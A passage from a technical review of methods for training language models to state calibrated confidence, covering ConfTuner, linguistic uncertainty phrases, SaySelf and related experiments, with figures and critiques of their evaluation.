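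Results from a classifier trained on top of the frozen Llama model pointed to a similar conclusion. When it started from the weights the model uses to choose its words, it had an average AUROC of 0.656 and an ECE of 0.131, not much worse than ConfTuner. When it started from random weights, its AUROC was lower, at 0.634, and its ECE was higher, at 0.200.

ConfTuner reduced accuracy somewhat. Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, though most other losses were smaller and a few scores rose. LACIE cut Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA to 18.5%, so the confidence scores from the two methods were partly for different answers.

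### GPT-4o's answers, second attempts and referrals

Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually don't let customers train it with a custom loss. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model to state a confidence in answers from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model from 2024. Over the five datasets, Llama's confidences had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. The average AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628, but about three-quarters of that gain came from StrategyQA. Prompting GPT-4o three times and averaging its stated confidences gave a better AUROC of 0.641 but a worse ECE of 0.150. Llama was evidently better at estimating how often GPT-4o is right than at identifying which of its answers are wrong.

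Li and colleagues also tested using the stated confidence for self-correction, where the model tries again whenever its confidence is below 50%. Accuracy for the ConfTuner version of Qwen rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, while Qwen without ConfTuner training got slightly worse on both. Without error bars, gains this small are weak evidence of improvement, and a model that correctly gives an answer low confidence may still be unable to produce a better one.

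Referring doubtful answers to a stronger model worked better. Li and colleagues sent the 100 to 400 answers with the lowest confidence to GPT-4o for revision. With the same number of referrals, choosing them by ConfTuner's confidence instead of untrained Llama's raised final accuracy by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and 5.5% on TruthfulQA. Referral depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so any confidence score with a good AUROC could work, even if it is poorly calibrated.

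### What the method still needs

ConfTuner doesn't need a confidence label, but it does need every training answer marked right or wrong, which requires an answer key or a reliable grader. GPT-4o graded the HotpotQA answers in both training and testing, so its mistakes could go unnoticed, as could those of Kapoor and colleagues' automatic grader. ConfTuner also can't train on questions that nobody has answered, which a method based on agreement between samples could do, at least in principle.

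Training with ConfTuner requires access to the model's weights and token probabilities, but using the finished model does not, because it writes its confidence as an ordinary number. The loss is simplest when each confidence value is a single token, and models differ in which numbers they represent as single tokens.

### Where the proof stops

The proof describes the best possible prediction for one question when the chance p of a right answer is known. In training, however, each of the 2,000 questions appears with only one answer, marked right or wrong, so there are no repeated results to average for any single question. The mismatch is greater under greedy decoding, because the model always gives the same answer to the same question and p is either 0 or 1. The ideal predictor in the proof would then always state 0% or 100% and never be wrong.

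Intermediate confidences arise because, as in Kapoor and colleagues' training, a real model can't tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. They carry over to new questions only if the model has learned general features of its answers. A model that memorized which answers were marked right could get a loss of zero, and the proof doesn't guarantee that its stated confidence would be calibrated on new questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on data quality, model design and how the optimization goes.

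ConfTuner's Qwen results show that training can end far from the optimum. On HotpotQA, the dataset it trained on, Qwen got 28.6% of the test questions right and had an ECE of 0.421. It hadn't even learned its average accuracy, since always printing "3" on the 0–9 scale would have given an ECE of about 0.05.

The form of the loss suggests a possible reason. Its slope with respect to the raw score of token k is

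$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k} = q_k\left[\left(z-\frac{k}{N}\right)^2 - \ell\right]$$

Because of the factor q_k, a token with almost no probability gets almost no gradient, however good a choice it would be. Cross-entropy, by contrast, gives the labeled token a large gradient even when the model assigns it almost no probability. An untrained chat model that puts nearly all its probability on the highest confidences may therefore take a long time to learn to use the lower ones. Li and colleagues don't test this. Ministral, which was about as overconfident at the start, learned much more with a higher learning rate.

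More data may help as well. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used ConfTuner's original Qwen settings to train Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.048 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.125 on three unseen sets of factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.815. In the same experiment, models trained on success rates and on agreement rates had ECEs of 0.227 and 0.236 on the unseen sets, and AUROCs of about 0.75. ConfTuner did better than both using only one right-or-wrong mark per answer, though it was run only once and the other models started from a different version of Qwen.

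Results on medical images were poorer. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) used ConfTuner to train MedGemma-4B, a Google model for medical text and images, on one set of image questions. ECE was 0.074 on new questions from that set, but 0.299 and 0.561 on two harder sets. On the hardest, the model got only 22% right. Its confidence there was far too high and, with an AUROC of 0.507, barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

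Senoglu and colleagues used the same loss in their own method, with success rates from ten answers in place of single marks. They agree that in theory it leads to the true probability, but report that "in practice the model collapses toward extreme confidence values". Their remedy is an added penalty on distance from 50%. If the Brier term has weight λ and the penalty has weight 1 − λ, and one ignores the other parts of their loss, the best confidence to state is no longer p but

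$$c = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\cdot 0.5$$

With λ = 0.7, the value used in one version, an answer with a 90% chance of being right should get a confidence of 78%, so the combined loss is no longer a proper scoring rule. But MedGemma trained with it had ECEs of 0.097 and 0.184 on the two harder sets. On the set it was trained on, its ECE was 0.184, worse than ConfTuner's.

Reasoning models pose a different problem, because the tokenized Brier score applies only to the final confidence. About 22% of the responses from the ConfTuner version of Qwen3-14B also mentioned a confidence in the reasoning before the answer. In 28% of those, the two figures differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model. In a typical case, the reasoning ends at "maybe around 60%" but the final confidence is 20%. The final figure may well be better calibrated, but it no longer follows from the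 reasoning the user has just read.

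## Numbers or words as the thing to be learned

ConfTuner's loss measures how far each possible confidence is from the outcome, so every confidence needs a numerical value. "67%" already has one, but a researcher must assign one to "probably". People usually express doubt in words, and several groups have trained models to do the same. To train a model on phrases, researchers must map them to probabilities and decide where in the answer the phrase should go.

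### From a probability to a phrase

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, worked with Google's Gemini 1.0 models in two sizes, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. Chaudhry and colleagues later presented the work as a workshop poster at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They built the training data as follows:

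1. The model answers each question four times under sampling.
2. A prompt containing solved examples asks the model whether each answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".
3. Isotonic regression, the method that Hager and colleagues used on agreement rates, corrects the score. It needs graded answers to 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, or 1,000 from AmbigQA, another set of factual questions.
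4. A table converts the corrected score into a phrase, which a program or a prompted language model adds to the answer.

The table comes from a 2019 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, who asked people what probabilities they associated with different expressions:

| Probability | Phrases |
|---|---|
| 100% | certain |
| 87–99% | almost certain, highly likely |
| 75–86% | very good chance, likely |
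| 63–74% | I believe, probably, probable |
| 40–62% | chances are about even |
| 18–39% | I doubt, unlikely |
| 2–17% | little chance, chances are slight, improbable, highly unlikely |
| 0–1% | impossible |

Chaudhry and colleagues limited the number of examples from each range to keep the phrases balanced. The final training sets had about 4,000 to 12,600 examples.

These labels need less grading than success rates do. Each score belongs to a single answer and comes from the model's own token probabilities, so only the questions used for the regression need an answer key. Chaudhry and colleagues also tried filtering out incorrect training answers, but this made no significant difference, so they kept them. In principle, the method could therefore train on questions without known answers, as could a method based on agreement rates.

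The method works only where the model can judge its own answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the true-or-false scores were poorly calibrated. The regression didn't correct them well enough, and Chaudhry and colleagues left the dataset out of the fine-tuning. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also mark it as true, a weakness that agreement rates share.

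### Before or after the answer

Chaudhry and colleagues tried putting the phrase before the answer, after it, and inside a sentence, as in "There is a very good chance that it is sulphur." Putting the phrase after the answer gave the lowest calibration error.

In theory the order needn't matter. For a question x, an answer a and a phrase c, the probability of the pair is the same either way:

$$P(a, c \mid x) = P(a \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, a) = P(c \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, c)$$

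A model writes from left to right, so what it writes first influences what follows. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 40%, always paired with "likely", and five wrong answers 12% each, always paired with "unlikely". If the answer comes first, greedy decoding produces "Canberra, likely". If the confidence phrase comes first, "unlikely" has a total probability of 60%, so greedy decoding produces that and then one of the wrong answers. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their result. A phrase at the end can't affect the choice of answer, which probably makes the fine-tuning easier.

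When the phrase came at the end, the fine-tuned models were well calibrated on new questions without further correction. This held for both sizes and for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions. However, Chaudhry and colleagues took the new questions from the datasets used in training, so the results don't show whether the skill transfers. They also didn't train a version that states percentages, so the comparison between words and numbers has to come from other experiments.

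### The same labels as numbers and as words

Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3's percentages with its five labels using two different training sets, which gives four results. Scores are multiplied by 100, and lower is better:

| Trained on | Tested on | Brier: percentages | Brier: five labels | ECE: percentages | ECE: five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Multi-answer | 22.0 | 29.0 | 16.4 | 24.0 |
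| Add-subtract | Multiply-divide | 15.5 | 12.7 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Multiply-divide | Add-subtract | 17.0 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Multiply-divide | Multi-answer | 36.3 | 30.5 | 40.7 | 30.2 |

The five labels do better in three of the four rows, but they were arbitrary names rather than words for confidence. Lin and colleagues first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", then found that "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" gave very slightly better results, and used the names throughout. The ordinary meaning of words like "high" evidently gave GPT-3 no advantage. With the names, GPT-3 had to learn from the training examples that one meant about 10% and another about 90%, so the experiment compares a short list of labels with a long one.

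A short list of labels may be easier to learn than a full range of percentages. With 2,700 training examples, each of five labels appears about 540 times on average, while each of 100 percentages appears about 27 times. Training with cross-entropy on examples of "70%" also doesn't directly teach the model about "71%". Lin and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compared phrases with numbers for stating confidence, though they mainly wanted the model to decline questions it couldn't answer. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions from LLaMA-2-Chat 13B and calculated the success rate for each question. If none of the ten was right, the training target was an apology for not being able to answer. Otherwise the target was one of the model's correct answers, preceded by a statement of its confidence. One version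 used a percentage, as in "I'm about 90% confident to answer the question correctly". The other used one of five phrases, from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that".

The two versions declined a similar share of the TriviaQA questions they couldn't answer, 61.1% with numbers and 58.9% with phrases. A model trained on the same kind of data, but without confidence stated before the answers, declined only 47.7%. Learning several degrees of confidence seems to have helped the model make the yes-or-no choice of whether to decline.

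The larger difference was in accuracy. The untrained model answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, the version with phrases 73.3%, and the version with numbers 69.8%. On a second set of questions, the figures were 49.6%, 49.5% and 47.0%. This suggests that phrases interfere less with the model's answers. The version with numbers did better on questions the model couldn't have known the answers to, which asked who wrote scientific papers from 2023. It declined to answer 87.3% of these, compared with 79.9% for the version with phrases. Yang and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so the experiment can't show whether answers given at "90%" were right 90% of the time.

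Both versions put the confidence before the answer, an order that produced poorer calibration than the reverse in Chaudhry and colleagues' work. The source of the labels may explain why this order did little harm here. A model can estimate a success rate before choosing an answer because the rate describes the question, whereas a true-or-false score describes one particular answer, which the model hasn't yet given when it states its confidence first.

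*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) uses only two confidence phrases. It checks the model's answer to each training question against the key, then trains the model on the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. These phrases record only whether the model's answer was right, so under greedy decoding they have the same problem as labels of "100%" and "0%".

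The most recent comparison gives numbers a clearer lead. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B in four confidence formats, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. The training questions were all mathematical. Each figure below is an average over eight test sets, multiplied by 100:

| Format | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
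|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 15.90 | 79.58 | 20.31 | 67.73 |
| Whole numbers, 0 to 9 | 14.06 | 84.14 | 16.70 | 69.36 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 | 12.13 | 86.05 | 19.30 | 71.23 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | 8.59 | 86.32 | 18.20 | 71.31 |

In mathematics, finer scales do better on both measures. Wang and colleagues say the finest scale has a low ECE because it can come closest to the true probability. In other subjects, the three words have an ECE only about two points higher than the finest scale's, and the 0-to-9 scale has the lowest. When Wang and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and used only reinforcement learning, the words had the lowest ECE in these other subjects, at 24.06, compared with 32.81 for either 0-to-1 scale. The advantage of a fine scale therefore seems to depend on the training and on how familiar the questions are.

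### What a short scale costs

Five labels can express only five values, which for Lin and colleagues were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. An answer with a 78% chance of being right has to count as 70%. The cost of this rounding is easy to calculate. If the true probabilities are spread evenly across a band of width w and the model always states the middle, the expected Brier score rises by the average squared distance from the middle:

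$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} u^2\,du = \frac{w^2}{12}$$

For five equal bands this is 0.0033, for three it is 0.0093, and for steps of one percentage point it is less than 0.00001. So switching a well-calibrated model from percentages to five labels should worsen its score by about 0.3 points on the scale that Lin and colleagues use. Their results for the two formats differ by 0.6 to 7.0 points, and the five labels usually score better. Differences in what GPT-3 learned must account for nearly all of these gaps.

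A model can also split its probability between two labels, which the single label it prints doesn't show. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns half its probability to "High" and half to "Medium", which averages out at 60%. When they used such averages instead of the most likely label, the Brier score for the five labels improved from 29.0 to 26.0 on Multi-answer but stayed at 12.7 on Multiply-divide. The scores for percentages improved by only 0.5 points on each. Part of the deficit on Multi-answer therefore came from printing a single coarse label, but a user who sees only the text can't recover the underlying probabilities.

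ECE is harder to compare between words and numbers, because the ECE for words depends partly on the probability assigned to each word. Suppose "high" counts as 83%, the middle of the top third of the scale, and a model is right 97% of the time when it uses the word. The ECE then includes a 14-point gap for those answers, even if the model used "high" for exactly the answers it should have. Changing the value of "high" to 97% would remove the gap without changing anything the model wrote.

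Rounding probably doesn't fully explain the differences among the numerical formats either. Switching from steps of 0.01 to steps of 0.05 changes a confidence by at most 2.5 points, but in Wang and colleagues' results, the ECE on mathematics differs by 3.5 points between the two formats. Some of that difference could be chance, since there are no error bars for the separate formats.

AUROC doesn't depend on the values assigned to the words, as long as their order stays the same. But a short scale lowers AUROC because all answers with the same word are tied. Using three words reduced it by 6.7 points on mathematics and 3.6 points in other subjects, compared with the finest scale. This matters most when software has to select the least certain answers for checking. If 400 of 1,000 answers are marked "low" and there is only time to check 100, the label doesn't show which 100 are least certain.

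### What a reader takes "likely" to mean

Chaudhry and colleagues used the same table to write the phrases and to score them. They put "likely" in the training data when the corrected score was between 75% and 86%, and counted it as the middle of that range in the tests. The tests show that the models learned the table, but a user who hasn't seen it may take "likely" to mean a different probability. Even official definitions vary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for anything from 66% to 100%.

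Misreading a phrase can cause more error than rounding. If answers marked "likely" are right 80% of the time but a reader takes the word to mean 65%, the misreading worsens the reader's expected Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, nearly seven times the loss from rounding to five labels. A percentage largely avoids this problem, though people may still act on it differently.

Low confidence is also awkward to express in words. Chaudhry and colleagues gave the language model that inserted phrases an example that answered a question about India's capital with "It is impossible that it is Delhi". "Delhi, 1%" at least makes clear that the model's answer is Delhi and that its confidence is low.

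The main arguments for words concern how people use chat models. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that phrases are more intuitive than raw numbers, fit more naturally into an answer and suit text that a computer will read aloud. They add that language can show why an answer is uncertain, for instance because the model lacks knowledge or the question is ambiguous. This is probably the strongest argument, since a single percentage can't show the reason, but none of the 16 phrases in their table shows it either. They used only unambiguous questions from AmbigQA so that lack of knowledge would be the only kind of uncertainty.

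Words may also be a better default than numbers when the user hasn't asked how confident the model is. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* argues that users shouldn't need a special prompt to find out that an answer is doubtful, so it fine-tunes the model to hedge when answering ordinary questions. In casual conversation, starting a sentence with "I think" would be much less intrusive than adding a percentage to every reply.

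### Trained on numbers, tested on words

A developer may not have to choose one format during training. The *ConfTuner* experiments trained models only on numbers, then asked the finished models to state their confidence as high, medium or low. Since these words have no fixed probabilities, the paper reports only AUROC, averaged here over five datasets:

| Model | Untrained, words | ConfTuner, words | ConfTuner, numbers |
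|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.572 | 0.651 | 0.674 |
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.629 | 0.686 |
| Ministral | 0.519 | 0.664 | 0.681 |

The models kept most of their ability to rank answers when they expressed confidence in words instead of numbers. Some loss is expected because three levels create ties, and it could be large on individual datasets. Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.766 with numbers and 0.596 with words. The results still suggest that training on numbers teaches a model something about its answers that it can express in other ways. If it had learned only which digits to print, its words would have been no better than the untrained model's.

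In another test, the prompt simply asked the Llama model to express its uncertainty when answering. The model wrote sentences such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and GPT-4o estimated the percentage each one implied. The average AUROC was 0.682, slightly above the 0.674 for numbers, but calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.148 compared with 0.108. Free sentences aren't limited to three levels, which may be why they ranked answers better than "high", "medium" and "low" did.

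Untrained Llama also did better with free sentences (ECE 0.191, AUROC 0.624) than with percentages (ECE 0.277, AUROC 0.592). Untrained chat models may therefore seem overconfident partly because they tend to write high numbers. However, the sentence scores depend on how GPT-4o interprets hedges, and human readers might interpret them differently.

As a practical compromise, a model trained on numbers with a proper scoring rule can give percentages to software and phrases to people.

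### Several claims in one answer

A biography may contain twenty factual claims, some well known and others close to guesses. One percentage at the end can't show which claims are uncertain, and a percentage after every sentence would be tiresome to read. Phrases can express doubt about a single claim, as in "She was born in Leeds, probably in 1931."

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains models to write long-form text that expresses confidence. To test calibration, a reader reads the text, then gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The text is well calibrated if the reader's probabilities are well calibrated. This approach needs no fixed table matching phrases to probabilities, because a word such as "likely" is a good choice only if it leads readers to an accurate forecast.

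Collecting forecasts from people throughout training would be expensive, so the method uses automatic substitutes. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, it derives confidence labels from agreement between samples, extends this approach to long answers, and follows the supervised stage with reinforcement learning. In tests, the trained model's text improved the calibration of forecasts by both real and simulated people. These forecasts were at least as accurate as those made with strong comparison models that had been trained with reinforcement learning to be factual.

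The improvement carried over to scientific questions that differed substantially from the training data. The model also made calibrated claims throughout biographies, a task it hadn't trained on, though the evaluation was simulated and didn't use human readers. Because the method combines both kinds of training, the final model's results don't show how much supervised fine-tuning would achieve alone.

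## Adding written reasons for doubt: SaySelf, 2024

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a few sentences explaining to users why its answer is doubtful, and then to state its confidence. For example, it might write that it isn't sure which town a building is in. The researchers claim that these explanations capture the model's internal uncertainty and that writing them improves the stated confidence that follows.

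### From a hundred answers to one explanation

Xu and colleagues worked mainly with Mistral-7B and built the training data from 90,000 HotpotQA questions:

1. The model answers each question 100 times under sampling and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. A program groups responses with similar meaning and keeps one at random from each group.
3. The program looks for the reference answer in the kept responses. If none contains it, the question is dropped. Otherwise the response that contains it becomes the target answer.
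4. The share of the 100 responses in that answer's group, rounded to a whole number out of ten, becomes the confidence label.
5. GPT-4 compares the kept responses and writes one to three sentences, in the first person, about the facts on which they disagree.
6. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the reasoning and answer, then GPT-4's explanation, then the confidence.

The label is an agreement rate, as in Uncertainty Distillation, but without the correction from held-out questions. It may also be too low, because the program groups whole responses. Two responses that reach the same answer by different reasoning can end up in different groups, and only one group counts toward the label.

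The instructions to GPT-4 include a worked example about which actor is married to an actress who starred in the film *Sky High*. The correct response, which names Kelly Preston as the actress, has a 6% share, while responses naming Kristen Bell have 33% and those naming Kelly Clarkson have 17%. The example explanation expresses uncertainty about the actress, with a high probability that she is Kristen Bell instead of Kelly Preston and some probability that she is Kelly Clarkson. By the formula in step 4, the confidence label would be 1 out of 10.

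A model trained on this example learns to give one answer and then argue that another is more likely. This happens because step 3 keeps the right answer no matter how rarely the model gave it. Keeping it supplies low-confidence labels without training the model on wrong answers, but a user who believed the explanation would switch to the wrong answer, Kristen Bell.

Xu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left the model stating similar confidences for right and wrong answers. They therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning. With z for the right-or-wrong mark and c for the stated confidence, the reward is

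$$R = 1 - 2(z - c)^2$$

This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so it is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't favor right answers. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns the full reward of 1, the same as a right answer given with 100% confidence. Average accuracy over six test sets still rose, from 56.6% before this stage to 58.4% after it.

### Results on six test sets

The test sets were HotpotQA, TruthfulQA, StrategyQA, FEVER (checking statements against Wikipedia), HaluEval (a test of hallucination) and ParaRel (facts asked about in different wordings). Xu and colleagues compared SaySelf with three untrained methods and three trained ones. The last three columns below are averages over the six sets:

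| Method | HotpotQA: AUROC | AUROC | Absolute error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for a score | 0.322 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 41.5% |
| Agreement between samples at test time | 0.577 | 0.551 | 0.454 | 55.8% |
| Asking whether the answer is correct | 0.664 | 0.569 | 0.461 | 50.2% |
| Training on "sure" and "unsure" (R-Tuning) | 0.653 | 0.573 | 0.439 | 48.8% |
| Training on agreement rates | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.408 | 49.5% |
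| Training on accuracy within groups of questions | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.444 | 55.5% |
| SaySelf | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.341 | 58.4% |

SaySelf had the best AUROC on every test set. It also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than the other methods. On a set containing both, its average confidence was 74% for answerable questions and 50% for unanswerable ones. No other method had a gap larger than 13 points.

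The evidence on calibration is much weaker. Xu and colleagues report absolute error as "ECE", but their formula averages the distance between each confidence and its outcome, |z − c|, without binning the answers. Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule, and it is misleading here. SaySelf got 35.85% of the HotpotQA questions right and scored 0.356. It would have scored 0.359 by stating 0% every time, and 0.460 by stating 36% every time, which would be perfectly calibrated. On HaluEval, stating 100% every time would have scored 0.158, compared with SaySelf's 0.266. These figures can't be compared with the ECEs from other experiments, and a low one doesn't show that a model is calibrated.

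On a second model, Llama 3 8B, SaySelf had the lowest absolute error on all three sets tested, with the same reservation.

### Do the explanations improve the confidence?

To find out what each part contributes, Xu and colleagues trained versions with parts removed. These are again averages over the six sets:

| Version | AUROC | Absolute error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SaySelf | 0.666 | 0.341 | 58.4% |
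| Without reinforcement learning | 0.597 | 0.365 | 56.6% |
| Without explanations | 0.484 | 0.403 | 51.7% |
| Without explanations or confidence labels | 0.577 | 0.433 | 47.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone gave an AUROC of 0.597, only slightly above R-Tuning's 0.573, so reinforcement learning accounted for much of SaySelf's lead. The explanations appear to matter even more, since removing them cut AUROC from 0.666 to 0.484.

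That drop is suspiciously large. Losing useful information should move AUROC towards 0.5, but the version without explanations scored below 0.5 on all six datasets, including the one it was trained on. It also ranked answers worse than the version with neither explanations nor confidence labels. Something besides the lack of explanations probably went wrong in training. Models can learn to rank their answers without explanations, as the ConfTuner experiments showed.

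Even a cleaner result would not show why the explanations help. They add text between the answer and the confidence, which gives the model more computation before it produces a number. They also mention alternative answers, whether or not those were serious candidates. Training one version on explanations from other questions and another on neutral text of the same length would separate these effects from the effect of a relevant explanation.

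The training data strongly encourages the model to base its confidence on the explanation. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the share of samples behind each response and told it to include these shares in its summary. The worked example does this with phrases such as "high probability". A model that has just written that Kristen Bell is more likely than Kelly Preston can learn to write a low confidence number from that statement alone. The explanation draws on 100 samples in training, but at test time the model has to write it itself. If it invents a doubt or misses a real one, the confidence will probably be wrong too.

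### Numbers alone can change the reasoning

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, by contrast, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) left written reasons out of the training targets. They trained two small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each problem, they sampled ten worked solutions and used the success rate as the confidence label.

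The model wrote its reasoning and answer first, then gave a number when asked how confident it was. Jang and colleagues applied the cross-entropy loss only to that number and the tags around it, so the training did not directly target the model's reasoning. But the LoRA matrices they trained affect everything the model writes, so the reasoning could still change as a side effect.

It did change. GPT-4.1 found self-checking in 20% of the trained Llama model's GSM8K responses, with phrases such as "let me double-check", compared with under 1.5% before training. Responses with the lowest stated confidence were also the longest, at nearly five times the untrained model's average length. Calibration and ranking improved as well, on GSM8K and on two sets that the models hadn't trained on: MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Each cell gives the score before and after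 training:

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.506 → 0.813 | 227 → 289 |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.496 → 0.677 | 250 → 292 |
| MATH-500 | Llama | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.496 → 0.630 | 417 → 559 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.599 → 0.603 | 445 → 478 |
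| ARC-Challenge | Llama | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.539 → 0.726 | 211 → 293 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.541 → 0.616 | 106 → 115 |

On GSM8K, correct labels made the Llama model's responses 62 tokens longer on average. In a control, random labels made them only about 13 tokens longer, and most of the small gain in accuracy disappeared. This supports the idea that the content of the labels matters, since practice in writing confidences explains little of the change in length.

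The accuracy gains call for more caution. On GSM8K they are under three points, not far above sampling noise for a test of about 1,300 problems. Llama gained 15 points on MATH-500, but it is odd that it improved most on problems it hadn't trained on, and Qwen gained only 1.4 points there. Formatting may explain part of Llama's gain, because the grader scores only the text inside the model's answer tags.

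Better formatting could account for the whole accuracy gain reported in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). After reinforcement learning, the model's average accuracy on factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, while the share of responses with the required answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Among responses with that line, accuracy was roughly 30% before training and 29% after.

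It is also unclear whether the Llama model checks its work *because* it is unsure. The model states its confidence after the reasoning, so low stated confidence can't have caused the checks. Some internal sign of doubt may produce both the checks and the low confidence. Or a long solution full of corrections may lead the model to state low confidence, or hard problems may need longer solutions and get more wrong answers. Difficulty can't explain the rise in checking, since the questions were the same before and after training, but it could explain much of the link between length and confidence.

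When Jang and colleagues had the model state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below the untrained model's. The drop was sharp unless they used a penalty like Kapoor and colleagues' to keep the reasoning close to the original. Training also collapsed when they left out the question about confidence and asked for the number as a second answer.

The self-checks come before the final answer and can change it, whereas SaySelf's model explains its doubt about an answer it has already given. Jang and colleagues' results still show that a model can learn to write more about its doubts without any examples of such writing.

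### Whose doubt does the explanation describe?

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue that a model should be able to express its own uncertainty in natural language, for example when it is equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers. For SaySelf, this suggests that an explanation is faithful if the doubts it mentions match the different answers that the trained model would give when sampled again.

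To test the explanations, Xu and colleagues sampled new responses from each model, grouped them, and had GPT-4 rate out of ten how well the explanation captured the disagreements among them. They used 100 questions per test set, giving priority to those with several distinct responses. SaySelf averaged 7.7, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model when asked to explain its confidence and 7.0 for the model trained on agreement rates. SaySelf did badly only on StrategyQA, where it scored 5.5 and the model trained on agreement rates scored 8.1. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the true-or-false format, which usually leaves only one or two distinct responses to compare.

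Two doctoral students rated 200 cases under the same instructions, and their scores correlated at 0.89 with GPT-4's. GPT-4 therefore applies the standard much as people do. But it also wrote the explanations used in training, so it may favor explanations in its own style. The gain over the untrained model is under one point. Because the test questions were weighted toward those on which the model's answers varied, the test provides little evidence on whether SaySelf invents doubts when its answers would all agree.

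The way the training explanations were written is a further reason for caution. GPT-4 was given several responses and told which was correct, but was instructed not to reveal either fact. The fine-tuned model has only the one response it has just written, so it can imitate a comparison of samples it hasn't drawn. In one of the paper's two case studies, about a co-founder of the company Zuffa, the model describes one candidate as appearing "in a response with lower confidence", although it had written no other response.

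The doubts themselves may still be genuine. The original samples came from the same model before fine-tuning, and the weights that produce a wrong town in some samples can also produce that town's name in an explanation. In the other case study, the question was when the Howard Centre's town was founded as a garden city. The model wrote that the building might well be in Letchworth instead of Welwyn Garden City, or possibly in Cambridge. All three places appeared among 100 samples. The match is good, but a model could also have guessed Letchworth and Welwyn from general knowledge, since both are well-known English garden cities.

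Three tests could tell these possibilities apart:

- **Compare the explanation with two sets of samples**, one from the model that wrote it and one from another model of similar accuracy. If it describes the model's own doubts, it should match the first set better.
- **Supply the fact that the explanation calls uncertain.** Once the prompt gives the Howard Centre's location, the model's answers should converge and its confidence should rise. Supplying an equally relevant fact that the explanation didn't mention should have less effect.
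- **Replace the explanation with one from another question** before the model states its confidence. If the number doesn't move, the model isn't using the explanation. If it does, the explanation affects the confidence, though it could still be a poor account of the model's doubts.

Xu and colleagues ran none of these. They acknowledge that if written reasoning doesn't reflect how a model reaches its answers, explanations built from that reasoning may be unfaithful too.

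### What reasoning adds and what it leaves out

Later work gives good evidence that writing out reasoning before stating a confidence can improve calibration. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested six reasoning models on six datasets and found them better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts.

*Read Your Own Mind* describes a more controlled experiment, which varied how much reasoning a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering each of 270 questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning and reached 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens. On factual questions, extra reasoning left accuracy about the same but still made confidence better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, so the benefit didn't depend on finding better answers.

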